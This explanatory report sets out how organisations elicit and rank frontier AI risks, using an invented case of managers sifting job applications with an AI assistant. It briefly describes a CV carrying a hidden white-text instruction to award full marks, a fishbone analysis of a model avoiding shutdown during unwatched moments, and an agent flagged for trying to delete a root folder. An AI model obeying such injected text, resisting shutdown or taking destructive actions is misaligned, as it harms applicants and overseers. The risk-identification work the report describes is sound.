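# How Institutions Identify and Prioritise Novel Risks from Frontier AI

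## What risk elicitation is and why institutions rely on it

Risk elicitation is the structured collection of people's judgments about what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is and how bad it would be. It can take the form of a workshop where staff list possible failures, or a questionnaire where specialists estimate a probability. The practice comes from general risk management. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets international standards for electrical technology, begins its descriptions of risk assessment techniques with a group for "eliciting views from stakeholders and experts" (IEC, 2019).

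Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time and the systems that companies build on them. Developers, regulators and the organisations that use these systems all depend on elicitation, because they have few past accidents to count and because a model's test scores do not measure real-world harm.

### The job-application case

Suppose a public body gives its staff a general-purpose AI assistant for drafting and summarising. It didn't buy the assistant for recruitment, but some managers, who each have a couple of hundred job applications to read, start using it for that. They paste in the applications and ask for a score and a one-line reason for every applicant. The scores look sensible, so the managers shortlist the highest-scoring applicants.

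The case is invented, but its parts are modelled on published examples. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), from the UK's Government Communications, describes Assist, a general-purpose assistant that supports communications staff in more than 200 government organisations. It also describes a fictional hiring manager, Sarah, who sifts applications with an AI tool. Her employer makes the training optional and requires her to check the scores. She reads the scores and the reasons for them, finds them plausible, changes nothing and never asks for a second assessor. If the tool is biased and every manager behaves like Sarah, discrimination becomes part of how the organisation hires, even though no single decision looks reckless.

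Sarah's employer at least chose the tool for sifting. The managers in the job-application case improvised, which adds a problem that Government Communications lists as "task-tool mismatch", where people use a tool for something its designers never intended or that it does badly.

### The basic vocabulary

| Term | In everyday words | In the job-application case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Anything that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination | The assistant marks down some kinds of CV; no rule covers its use in hiring |
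| Event | Something that happens, or something expected that fails to happen | A manager accepts a low score without reading the application |
| Consequence | What the event does to the things people care about | A qualified applicant loses an interview |
| Likelihood | The chance that it happens | How many qualified applicants in a thousand lose out this way |
| Severity | How bad the consequence is | One missed interview, or years of skewed hiring |
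| Risk | The possibility as a whole, with its causes, chance and effects | Managers trust biased scores, and the body turns away good applicants because of who they are |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in its vocabulary *Risk Management* (2022). This is broader than ordinary usage because the effect can be welcome. Safety standards define risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to this definition for frontier AI. However, the broad definition has the advantage that someone must name the objective. The managers' shortcut, for example, looks like a success if the public body's only objective is faster hiring.

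Risk managers call a risk source that is dangerous in itself, such as high voltage, a hazard. Other sources can still produce harm. When lines of authority are unclear, for example, new uses of the assistant go ahead without approval because nobody knows who should approve them.

ISO's entry for likelihood matters most for elicitation because it allows people to determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively", in words or in numbers. An expert's considered opinion is therefore a legitimate input under ISO's vocabulary, though its quality depends on how it was collected.

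### Where judgment enters the process

Most organisations that manage risk formally follow some version of ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018). ISO confirmed the guidelines in 2023 and has since drafted a third edition; comments on the draft closed on 1 March 2026. Ziosi and colleagues adapt the process to frontier AI in five stages (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation), each of which requires human judgment.

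**Planning.** The organisation decides what the exercise covers and how much risk it will accept. ISO asks that these criteria reflect the organisation's values and take account of stakeholders' views, so no measurement can settle them. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can gather evidence on whether an aircraft meets that limit, but someone first had to choose it. The public body must similarly decide how many unfair rejections it will accept. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies, describes setting this "risk appetite" as the hardest part of the work.

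**Identification.** People use past data, theory and opinion to find and describe risks, which they usually enter in a risk register. The risks they record depend heavily on who takes part. If the public body invites only its IT team, the sifting may never come up, because the IT team doesn't know about it. ISO tells organisations to consider participants' biases, assumptions and beliefs at this stage.

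In the analysis step, the organisation estimates how likely each risk is and how severe its consequences would be. ISO accepts that differences of opinion and bias may influence these estimates, and asks the organisation to document those influences and report them to decision makers. For example, if one expert puts the chance of a risk at 1% and another at 20%, decision makers should be told about the disagreement, because an average of 10.5% alone would hide it.

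During **evaluation**, the organisation compares the results with the criteria from planning. This requires judgement because the risks do not share a unit. Ziosi and colleagues point to financial losses from cyberattacks, physical harm from weapons, erosion of public trust and violations of individual rights. They find it unclear how to add these up, or whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

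**Mitigation.** The organisation picks measures to reduce the risk, then assesses the risk again. ISO calls this step "treatment", which also includes buying insurance or accepting the risk. Ziosi and colleagues leave those two options out because neither reduces harm. Many safeguards for frontier AI are too new to have a track record, so people must judge whether they will work. For example, the public body could require managers to read every application before they look at its score, but somebody would have to guess how many managers will comply.

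The steps do not have to run in strict order, and ISO describes the process as iterative. Suppose the public body bans sifting with the assistant, and managers turn to chatbots on their own phones. The ban has created a privacy risk that was not in the register, so the body returns to identification.

### Listing risks and estimating them

Risk elicitation covers two tasks that are easy to run together. People list risks during identification, and they estimate likelihood and severity during analysis.

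A listing question is open-ended, such as "What could go wrong if managers use the assistant on job applications?" The worst outcome is missing a risk, so it makes sense to ask people in different jobs and welcome unusual answers. The IEC's description of brainstorming keeps criticism of ideas separate from the session that produces them.

An estimating question has to be closed, so that everyone answers the same question. "Biased hiring" is a good entry on a list of risks, but nobody can put a probability on it until someone specifies an event, a population and a period. A closed question would be how many of the next 1,000 qualified applicants whose applications a manager scores with the assistant will miss an interview that a careful human reader would have given them. The danger in estimating is that people will believe a wrong number.

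Listing risks and scoring them may also call for different people. A recruitment clerk who has watched managers skip their checks might add the most valuable risk to the list without knowing how common the habit is across the organisation. A statistician might be able to estimate how common it is but not have thought to list it. A body that asks the same people to do both tasks in one meeting has probably designed the meeting for only one of them.

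AI testers use the word "elicitation" for a different activity. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses "capability elicitation" to mean drawing out abilities that a trained model has but does not show in response to a simple query. Testers do this by writing better prompts, giving the model tools such as a command line, or generating many answers and keeping the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. This work does not involve asking people for their opinions about risk, but it can affect those opinions. If testers draw out too little, the experts who later read the results will underestimate what the model can do.

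### Why frontier AI forces reliance on judgment

Risk assessment traditionally begins with what a product is for, but a general-purpose assistant has no single purpose. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, the prompt, and the tools and other software around it, and they describe existing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature. A specification of the public body's assistant would not have mentioned job applications. The managers knew about that use, and asking them was the obvious way to find out.

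AI also has a short history of incidents to learn from. Aviation investigators can reconstruct a crash from its flight recorder, and over decades they have learned that most accidents begin with mundane problems such as poor maintenance and miscommunication. Government Communications wanted similar lessons for AI at work but found few past cases, so it turned to thought experiments like the one about Sarah. Databases of AI incidents exist, but they depend largely on voluntary reports and over-represent events that attract publicity.

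The limited historical data that exists goes out of date. The UK Government warns that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against, because models, data and uses all keep changing. A public body that measured its AI assistant's error rate in spring may be running a different model by autumn. Developers also often assess a model early in its life, but many harms appear only after other organisations have built it into products that large numbers of people use.

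Testing might seem to be the way out, and developers do test their models extensively. But as Ziosi and colleagues stress, capability tests establish what a model can do, which is not the same as the risk it poses. A simple formula for the job-application case shows the gap. Let *H* be the number of qualified applicants who wrongly lose an interview in a year:

$$H = N \times u \times b \times (1 - c)$$

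*N* is the number of qualified applicants, and *u* is the share whose applications managers sift with the assistant. *b* is the share of these sifted applicants whom the assistant wrongly scores below the cut, and *c* is the share of those errors that a manager catches.

A test of the assistant can estimate *b*. It can't supply *u* or *c*, which depend on what managers do on a busy afternoon. Take some made-up figures: 10,000 qualified applicants and a tested error rate of 2%. If managers use the assistant for 5% of applicants and catch 80% of its errors, two people a year lose out. If they use it for 30% and catch 10%, the number is 54. The model and its test result are identical in both cases, and the harm differs by a factor of 27. (Even *b* is shaky, since results can shift with small changes in the wording of a prompt.)

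Both *u* and *c* can be measured. The public body could log how staff use the assistant and have second assessors re-mark a sample of applications. The UK Government recommends combining historical data, analysis of the model, expert judgment, and experiments during early releases. For a risk that would show up weekly, the body would need to rely on judgment only until it had data.

The objection is weak for rare and severe risks, because waiting for data would mean waiting for the disaster to happen. Ziosi and colleagues say expert elicitation may be necessary for such risks. That would not make it accurate, and they add that its proper use and limits remain underexplored for frontier AI.

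### Three senses of "novel"

People who call an AI risk novel can mean at least three things. The organisation may never have had to deal with the risk. The risk may be missing from published catalogues of AI risks. Or nothing like it may have happened anywhere.

The job-application risk is novel only to the organisation. The press has reported on biased recruitment algorithms for years, and unfair discrimination is a standard entry in risk catalogues. The public body can learn from others' experience, provided someone notices that managers are using AI to sift applications.

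It can be hard to establish that no catalogue already lists a risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Only about five of the frameworks (7%) included risks from several AI systems interacting, and about two (3%) included risks concerning the welfare of AI systems. A team that consulted one popular framework could easily conclude that such a risk was new. Searching for a word may also miss the risk or find the wrong one, since "privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to government surveillance.

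A risk can also appear in the catalogues and still have no precedent. Writers have described a permanent loss of human control over an AI system at length, for example, but there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Institutions therefore depend most on estimation for unprecedented risks, whereas an organisation facing a risk that is new only to itself mostly needs to consult someone who already knows about it.

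### Who does the eliciting

Deployers, developers and regulators each know about different parts of the problem. A deployer, like the public body, uses a system and can find out what its staff do with it, but it rarely knows much about how the model was trained or tested. A developer builds the model and holds the test results, but learns about many uses late or never. A regulator sets or enforces rules for many organisations and can compare what they report, though it depends on them for much of its information.

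They also make different decisions. The public body must decide whether managers may keep using the assistant for hiring, and under what conditions. The developer must decide whether to release a model at all. Most frontier developers do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a halt, and they set these themselves. In US aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A hiring or data protection regulator might ask only whether the public body treated its applicants lawfully, without ever examining the model.

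Some organisations have more than one role. Ziosi and colleagues cite Microsoft and Google as companies that both produce AI systems and provide them to others. Government Communications built Assist in-house for the civil servants who use it. A public body that retrains a bought model on its own past hiring decisions takes on part of the developer's job, including the duty to ask what the model might learn from those decisions.

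## Workshops that search for risks with structured questions

In a risk workshop, a small group spends a few hours working through prepared questions about how a system could cause harm. The workshop should produce a list of risks specific enough to estimate later. Chemical companies, ship operators and hospitals ran workshops like this long before generative AI existed, and AI workshops mostly borrow their techniques.

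### How a workshop runs

The organiser first decides the scope, and a task makes a good one. In the job-application case, the public body could examine how staff shortlist applicants with the AI assistant's help, from the closing date to the interview invitations. The people who do that task can describe it step by step, and nobody has to settle what the assistant is for. "The AI assistant" would be too wide a scope, because staff use it for everything from minutes to speeches, and "drafting and summarising" would be too narrow, because it leaves out hiring. For a large system, the UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, a guide to one of the techniques described below, recommends splitting the system into sections and making them smaller where the controls are complex or the consequences could be severe.

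*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) advises teams to write down points that seem out of scope and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change.

The Ministry of Defence recommends a team of four to eight, including a leader and a recorder. At least one member should know the technology, and one or two should have experience of operating it. For the public body, that could mean an IT officer, two managers who have sifted applications with the assistant, a recruitment clerk and an equality adviser, plus the leader and recorder. The managers may be the hardest to get, because they have to admit to using the assistant without approval. Promising them beforehand that the workshop won't lead to disciplinary action probably helps.

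Before any discussion, everyone spends five or ten minutes writing down risks alone. This helps because once someone senior has spoken, the others tend to stay close to that topic, and a clerk may not want to contradict a manager. The leader then reads the notes aloud without saying who wrote them. It is also useful to know if three people independently wrote the same thing.

Next come the structured questions. The leader announces a category, such as human error, and the group thinks of as many questions as it can before answering any of them. People who stop to answer lose their train of thought and forget what they were about to ask. The leader also has a checklist drawn from past accidents, standards and legislation, and brings it out only when the group has run dry. (The guide is inconsistent here. One passage tells the leader to send the checklist round before the session, and another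 says participants shouldn't have it. Keeping it back fits better with the ministry's concern that a team will lean on the checklist and stop thinking.)

The recorder then reads out the questions one at a time. For each, the group says what would happen, which safeguards exist and whether they are good enough. If they aren't, the group recommends further action. A leader who is short of time can begin with the questions that seem to involve the most severe hazards, provided the group gets to the rest.

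Merging duplicates takes judgement. When two researchers working with Potts and colleagues independently matched two lists of risks from the same clinic, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One list had a single entry for a patient who doesn't know about an invitation, while the other had two entries for invitations that went astray at different points. The researchers added a category for partial matches and discussed the rest. A cautious rule for a workshop is to merge two entries only if they share both a source and an event, since different sources usually need different fixes.

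Finally, someone writes up each risk as a source, an event and a consequence. "AI bias" isn't yet a usable entry because it leaves out who does what and who suffers. The group can use a template: "Because of [source], [event] may happen, which would lead to [consequence]." If the group can't fill in one of the three, that part needs more questions.

### Techniques that start from a cause

The techniques differ mainly in their starting point. In some, participants start with a cause or a departure from normal and ask what follows. In others, they start with a harm and ask what could have produced it.

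Hazard identification, or HAZID, is the loosest of the forward techniques. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as structured brainstorming, usually early in a project, to identify hazards, their possible triggers and consequences, and existing or planned controls. Starting early helps when the design can still change, but it is also a weakness with a general-purpose assistant, because many of the uses don't exist yet. A HAZID session held when the public body bought its assistant would probably have covered leaked documents and invented facts but missed the risks of using it in hiring.

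The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) adds question categories and a set format for recording the answers. The chemical industry developed it as a quicker alternative to HAZOP, described below. The leader takes the group through categories such as operating errors, measurement errors, equipment malfunction and emergency operations, and the members ask "what if?" questions under each. The recorder fills in a row for every question, with columns for the consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendation.

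The Ministry of Defence illustrates this with two ships transferring fuel. The team asks what would happen if the operator connected the hose to the wrong tank, and finds that the tank could overfill. The existing safeguard is the operator's training. The team doesn't think this is enough, so it recommends that a second person check the tank before the transfer starts.

SWIFT works fairly well for a system with no fixed purpose, because participants can ask "what if staff use it for something else?" But it relies entirely on what the participants know. If nobody asks an important question, a later reviewer will struggle to notice, because there is no formal structure to check the questions against.

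A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) does have that structure. The team goes through the system item by item and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter. Each combination describes a possible deviation from the design, and the team looks for both its causes and its consequences. In the job-application case, applying "less" to "text read" describes an assistant that processes only the first pages of a long application. An open discussion could easily miss this plausible fault.

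The difficulty is that a deviation needs an intended design to deviate from. The public body's assistant has no design for sifting applications. The team would first have to write down how sifting ought to work, and then repeat the exercise for every other use it cared about. The number of combinations grows quickly, and many of them mean little. (What would "more" reasoning be, and would it be a fault?)

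In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts break the system into parts and ask how each could fail, why, with what effect and under what controls. Ziosi and colleagues group it with the backward techniques because it traces failures to their causes, but Card, Ward and Clarkson, in *Beyond FMEA* (2012), call it bottom-up. Both descriptions are fair, because the analyst starts at the failure and traces both its causes and its effects. Card, Ward and Clarkson suggest running SWIFT first so that the team can use FMEA, the slower method, more efficiently.

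FMEA suits a pump better than a language model, because the public body can't take the model apart and the assistant can mislead a manager without any identifiable part having failed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a 2025 analysis of real-world incidents, was similarly limited because the researchers couldn't examine a system's components, functions or control actions through public reports. Koessler and Schuett (2023) excluded many techniques built for hardware reliability from their review, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, partly because AI systems may be too complex for such techniques. They add that these techniques could become useful again if, for example, AI becomes part of critical infrastructure.

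Potts and colleagues compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA, a more structured method. They ran both on the same London blood-thinning service in a single day, with a different group of five people for each. SWIFT took two hours and found 61 risks, while FMEA took six hours, including lunch, and found 72. SWIFT therefore found more than twice as many risks per hour, but the FMEA group also had to rate the risks and analyse some of them further, and the researchers judged that it found more of the serious ones. Each method missed more than half of the risks the other found. Because only one small group used each method, it is hard to tell how much the results depended on the method and how much on the participants.

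Forward reasoning can also continue past the first consequence. The Futures Wheel, for example, maps the effects of a change and then the effects of those effects.

### Techniques that start from a harm

In a fishbone analysis, the group writes one unwanted outcome at the head of a drawing shaped like a fish skeleton. The main bones are categories of cause, such as people, equipment, methods and management. The group asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" under each category until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett give an aviation example in which a tyre fails. One cause under equipment is mismatched tyres, which can result from a mechanic replacing an old tyre with a newer version.

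They suggest that AI companies could do the same before a risky test. The head might be "the model avoids being shut down", and one bone might be the testing process itself. The company could then ask whether there are moments when nobody is watching the model, such as a change of shift. It can ask questions like this without knowing everything the model could do.

However, the group will miss the causes in any category it leaves out, and the diagram can't show causes that reinforce each other. In the job-application case, managers who trust the scores check fewer applications, so they discover fewer errors and trust the scores more. A fishbone diagram would put "too much trust" and "too little checking" on separate bones, without showing that each makes the other worse.

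Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with such loops directly. It comes from an accident model that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, in which safety depends on how people, software and organisations control one another. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out its four steps, which would look like this for the public body:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. A loss is any violation of something a stakeholder values, so "applicants don't get fair consideration" counts. A hazardous condition would be a shortlist that leaves out qualified applicants whose applications nobody has read.
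2. It draws who controls what, and what information comes back. The HR department sets rules for managers, who instruct the assistant and approve the shortlist. Scores come back to the managers. Nothing comes back to HR about the people they rejected.
3. It looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation. Here, a manager approves the shortlist before reading the low-scoring applications.
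4. It asks how that could come about. Perhaps the manager assumes that an employer wouldn't supply a tool it hadn't tested for hiring, and no feedback ever corrects the assumption.

The public body could reject people unfairly even if no component failed and the assistant performed exactly as its maker intended. STPA can therefore find risks that inspecting the model alone would miss.

STPA is also hard to apply to AI because the team has to draw a boundary around what it can control, and a manager using a chatbot on a phone is arguably outside it. People agree that a plane crash is a loss, but Rismani and colleagues note that the harms of AI are contested and depend on context. Uncertain capabilities and complex outputs add to the difficulty. After trying STPA on three systems (a warning tool for infant sepsis, an insulin controller and image generators for storyboards), they wrote an adapted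 guideline called PHASE to address these problems. The work was slow. The insulin study involved monthly meetings over eight months, and the storyboard study took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The researchers also chose cases where they could work closely with developers, which an organisation that buys its assistant from a large company usually can't do.

A pre-mortem needs much less preparation. The leader tells the group to imagine that the project has already failed, and each person writes down why. They share the reasons and then change the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein presents it mainly as a way to make dissent safe (*Performing a Project Premortem*, Harvard Business Review, 2007). Someone who would hesitate to call the leader's project flawed can explain why it failed, because the leader has asked everyone to assume that it did.

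The exercise doesn't require anyone to describe the system or define its boundaries, which makes it attractive for general-purpose AI. But it doesn't guarantee that participants will cover the full range of risks, because they write whichever stories occur to them. If the leader specifies the failure too closely, they will write variations on one story.

Evidence for the pre-mortem is weaker than its popularity suggests. Klein cites a finding that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at identifying reasons for outcomes. Collins notes in *The premortem* that this 1989 study is the only citation in Klein's article and that the academic literature is thin. In experiments on sports predictions and personal goals, Gandhi (2021) found that pre-mortems reduced confidence compared with imagining success. But they also worsened attribution bias, a skew in how people assign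 credit and blame, and did not affect whether people acted to improve their results. If this bias carries over to workshops, managers might blame the supplier's model for the imagined failure and say little about their own checking. Pairing the pre-mortem with questions about specific steps, as in SWIFT or STPA, would be a sensible precaution.

### The UK government's hidden-risks toolkit

The techniques above come from other industries, and their checklists refer to equipment such as hoses and pumps. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit*, which Government Communications published in June 2025, supplies questions about the use of AI at work. The team wrote it while rolling out Assist, which it began piloting in November 2023. Catalogues of general AI risks already existed, but the team found no practical way to work out which risks a specific tool would create in a given workplace.

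The team uses "hidden" to describe unintended consequences that go unnoticed until they become a crisis. One of its examples is Marco, whose employer automates all his easy tasks so that he can concentrate on difficult ones. The easy tasks had given him rest, and without them he becomes exhausted and less productive, even though a test of the AI tool would show no fault.

The team developed its categories by screening a random sample of early prompts to Assist and asking how each kind of use could backfire. It then refined the categories using existing risk catalogues and consultations inside and outside government. The table pairs each of the six categories with one of its prompt questions, shortened, and with what the public body might find by asking it.

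| Category | A prompt question | In the job-application case |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Will time pressure stop people checking outputs? | A manager has one afternoon for 200 applications |
| Task-tool mismatch | Could people use the tool for something it wasn't designed for? | A drafting assistant ends up ranking people |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | What might the roll-out imply about the organisation's priorities? | Managers conclude that speed matters more than careful reading |
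| Workflow and organisational challenges | Could staff lose skills that they need to keep? | New managers never learn to sift by hand |
| Ethics | Could the tool make biased decisions faster or more frequent? | Many teams apply the same skewed scoring |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | Does the task need something only a person can provide? | Nobody spots the unusual career that suits the post |

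The questions are the core of a five-step process. An organisation sets up a mixed working group, lists possible risks, prioritises them, develops ways to monitor and reduce them, and keeps reviewing the list. The Assist group drew on 13 kinds of role, including developers, behavioural scientists and HR specialists, and also surveyed and interviewed users. From interviews and prompts, the team learned that many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans. The team could then ask whether Assist did those tasks well and, if not, whether the team could improve it.

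Government Communications calls the exercise a pre-mortem, but participants don't have to imagine that the project has failed. Most of the questions are about what could happen, so the method is closer to SWIFT with a checklist written for AI.

Teams record their answers in a risk register, using a spreadsheet template that accompanies the toolkit in Government Communications' *A human-centred approach to scaling and de-risking AI tools* (2025). They are supposed to write down every risk they think of, however unlikely, and filter the list afterwards. The Assist team began with over 100 hypothetical risks and cut them to 33 priorities based on how likely and severe it expected each to be. Each team member took charge of one category, and the team meets every fortnight for 45 minutes to discuss what has changed. It has demoted risks that didn't materialise and added new ones. The UK Government's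 later AI Risk Management Toolkit has a similar design, with critical questions and a workbook.

Government Communications reports no comparison showing whether the toolkit finds more risks than a group would find without it. One team listed over 100 risks, but it had been told to write down everything. Surveys, interviews and prompt samples also contributed to the list, so it is unclear how much was due to the questions. A fair test would give two similar groups the same AI tool and only one of them the prompt questions, then have someone who doesn't know which list is which count the distinct risks. Until someone runs such a test, the case for the toolkit is that its questions take little effort to ask and cover staff behaviour that tests of a model can't detect.

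### Starting from a catalogue

Open brainstorming draws on what the participants know. A team can instead take a published taxonomy and decide which of its risks apply. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies to AI companies, since a gap between categories can also point to a risk that nobody has listed. But risk catalogues can be very long, and a team that reads one straight through will probably tire before the end.

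In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at IBM for choosing which risks to consider. They start from how the model will be used, because making things up is a serious problem in a model that summarises search results but perhaps no problem in one that suggests plots for a novelist.

They took five risks from IBM's catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas: false statements (hallucination), toxic output, prompt injection, restrictions on how a model may be used, and personal information in data. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input to change what it does. A panel of five AI risk researchers then listed the conditions under which each risk would deserve attention, 14 in all. For toxic output, one condition was that the developer had not screened the training data for toxic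 content.

The IBM team converted the conditions into questions and divided them among three questionnaires, according to who would know the answers and when:

- When a project begins, its owner describes the problem, the users and the people affected, and says whether outsiders could supply input. No data science knowledge is necessary.
- When the organisation acquires a model, a data scientist searches its documentation for answers about the training data. "Not found in the documentation" is a valid answer.
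- Once there is both a use and a model, a data scientist checks that the model's terms permit the use.

Piorkowski and colleagues imagine a chatbot that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. Strangers can type into it and see its replies, and some may be malicious, so the answers to the structured questions flag prompt injection. They would also flag toxic output if the documentation doesn't mention toxic training data, because nothing rules it out. Each flag marks only a "potential" risk, which someone still has to review using the project owner's description to decide whether it matters for this use.

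In the job-application case, the questionnaires would prompt a manager to consider that the assistant's input comes from other people, which the manager may never have thought about. But two of the three questions behind the prompt-injection flag concern malicious *users* who can send input and see the output. Job applicants don't use the assistant or see their scores, so a manager who read the questions literally would answer no to both, even though an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV. The danger would still come up, because one of the conditions for hallucination covers instructions in content that people supply, but few would look for it under that heading.

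A larger problem is that somebody has to describe a project in the first questionnaire, and the managers never had one. The framework also leaves out risks that don't belong to a part of the AI system, such as effects on jobs and communities. Marco's exhaustion would be hard to find with it. The IBM team says the framework needs to be used alongside other methods.

It therefore makes sense to brainstorm first and consult the catalogue afterwards, as the Ministry of Defence recommends for its checklists. Participants can then share what they know about their work before the catalogue narrows their thinking, and the catalogue can add technical risks that none of them had heard of. This is a judgement about how people think, and the IBM paper doesn't test it, since it offers only an invented example.

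### The job-application workshop

Suppose the public body now holds its workshop with the seven people described earlier. Several notes from the silent listing contain only the word "bias". The leader reads them out and turns to the what-if questions.

Under "human error", the equality adviser asks what happens if a manager accepts a low score without reading the application. One of the managers says this is how it normally works, and that with 200 applications, you read the top 20. The clerk adds that people returning from career breaks seem to have disappeared from recent shortlists. Nobody knows whether the assistant is the reason, but the group now has something specific to investigate, and the recorder merges the "bias" notes into it.

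The next category is outside influences. What if an applicant hides a line in a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to award full marks? The managers assume the assistant would ignore the line. The IT officer explains that the assistant can't reliably distinguish a manager's request from text the manager has pasted in.

The third question, from the heading of measurement errors, is whether the assistant might score the same application differently on different days. The leader almost skipped this heading because it sounded like something for engineers. One manager had scored half of a batch on a Monday and the rest on the Thursday. The IT officer says the supplier sometimes updates the model without notice, so the two halves may have been judged by different standards.

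The leader ends with a pre-mortem. She asks the group to imagine that, a year from now, the public body has had to stop using the assistant in recruitment after an embarrassing failure, and to write down what happened. The clerk writes that a rejected applicant asked for the reasons and the body had no record of them, because managers had deleted their chats with the assistant. The what-if questions missed this because they only covered steps up to the shortlist. A complaint would arrive after the interview invitations, which is outside the agreed scope, but the group keeps the risk and extends the scope to cover complaints.

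The recorder writes four entries:

| Found by | Source | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if: human error | The assistant may mark down career breaks, and managers read only the highest-scoring applications | A manager rejects a qualified applicant without reading the application | The applicant loses an interview, and people with career breaks lose out across the organisation |
| What-if: outside influences | The assistant can't reliably tell a manager's instructions from text in an application | An applicant hides an instruction in a CV and gets an inflated score | A weaker applicant takes a stronger one's interview place |
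| What-if: measurement errors | The supplier updates the model without notice, and nobody compares scores across versions | A manager ranks applications from before and after an update in one list | Applicants gain or lose interviews because of the day on which the manager scored them |
| Pre-mortem | No rule requires managers to keep the assistant's scores and reasons | A rejected applicant asks for an explanation, and the public body can't reconstruct the decision | The applicant can't properly challenge the rejection, and the body can't find others it treated the same way |

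Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should also record the scope, the assumptions, the methods used to find the risks and any later changes. In this register, the recorder notes that the group assumed about 200 applications per vacancy, had no test results for the assistant, and based the link with career breaks on one clerk's impression.

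## Interviews and surveys of people who build and use AI

In the job-application workshop, a manager said in front of an equality adviser that managers normally read only the top 20 of 200 applications. Many people would have kept quiet about this in front of an adviser, but would be more likely to mention it in a private interview. Surveys can reach people whom nobody has time to interview.

### What people say in private

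Columbia University's *Qualitative Interviews*, a guide for public health workers, recommends one-to-one interviews especially for sensitive subjects. Much of what an organisation needs to know about its AI tools is sensitive, because talking about it could get the speaker or a colleague into trouble at work.

Interviews can uncover workarounds that usage logs miss. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) studied Argonne National Laboratory, a US research centre that had launched an internal chatbot called Argo. According to the usage logs, fewer than one in ten staff used Argo in any month, but the logs did not record ChatGPT use. In interviews, one manager said he used ChatGPT instead, though not with sensitive data. Another said that outside chatbots were more capable than the older model behind Argo.

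Near misses are also easy to lose track of, because they harm nobody and often go unrecorded. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use software tools and carry out several steps with little supervision. One developer recalled that a cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all other files and folders on a computer.

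People may also doubt a superior's decision. In the job-application case, the recruitment clerk might believe that managers skip applications because the head of HR has set a target for faster hiring. She is unlikely to say so in a workshop if the head of HR will read the notes.

An interviewer can also ask why someone ranked risks in a particular order. One IBM developer ranked attackers exploiting misplaced trust in an agent last of five risks because the issue was "much longer along the road map". The ranking reflects the team's schedule much more than the danger, but a risk register that recorded only the ranking would make the risk look minor.

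Privacy doesn't always make people more open, though. *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews* (Guest, Namey and colleagues, 2017) describes a randomised study of the two formats. Nobody had asked about mental illness, but it came up 15 times in 40 focus groups and only six times in 40 individual interviews, according to FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*. Perhaps one person's openness encouraged the others. The result went against earlier studies. Each focus group also contained several people, so the interviews may still have produced more disclosures per person. Disclosing something personal to a group may also be different from admitting to a shortcut in front of your boss.

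A public body with time for both interviews and a workshop could do the interviews first and share the findings at the workshop without naming anyone, so that no participant would have to be the first to admit something.

### From a recent event to a ranking

A sound interview starts with a recent event. Most managers will know the right answer to "Do you check the assistant's scores?" If the interviewer instead says "Tell me about the last vacancy you shortlisted for", the manager describes what happened, and the interviewer can keep asking what they did next. Lee and colleagues similarly asked developers to recall the last time their team had discussed a specific risk.

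Hypothetical scenarios come next, because a manager's own experience only covers what has already gone wrong. The interviewer could ask, "Suppose the supplier changed the model halfway through your batch. How would you find out?" Scenarios come after the questions about experience because they also suggest answers. An interviewer who opens with a story about biased scores will probably hear about bias for the rest of the interview.

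Ranking works best near the end of an interview, once the interviewee has several risks in mind. The IBM developers sorted five cards on an online board, then explained why they had put one at the top and another at the bottom. Each developer also drew a bow-tie diagram for a risk that the team had tried to reduce, with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then added the controls that the team had applied to the causes and consequences, which showed whether anyone had acted on the risk.

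These interviews and the ones at Argonne took place remotely. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* describes limited evidence that people say less online but that researchers get to the main themes more efficiently.

Afterwards, researchers code the transcripts. They attach a short label, or code, to each relevant passage and group the codes into themes. With some invented quotations from managers, it might look like this:

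| What a manager says | Code | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| "I had 200 to get through by Friday." | Time pressure | Why managers skip checks |
| "The reasons it gives always sound sensible." | Plausible explanations | Why managers skip checks |
| "When ours is down I use the one on my phone." | Unapproved tool | Uses that the body doesn't know about |

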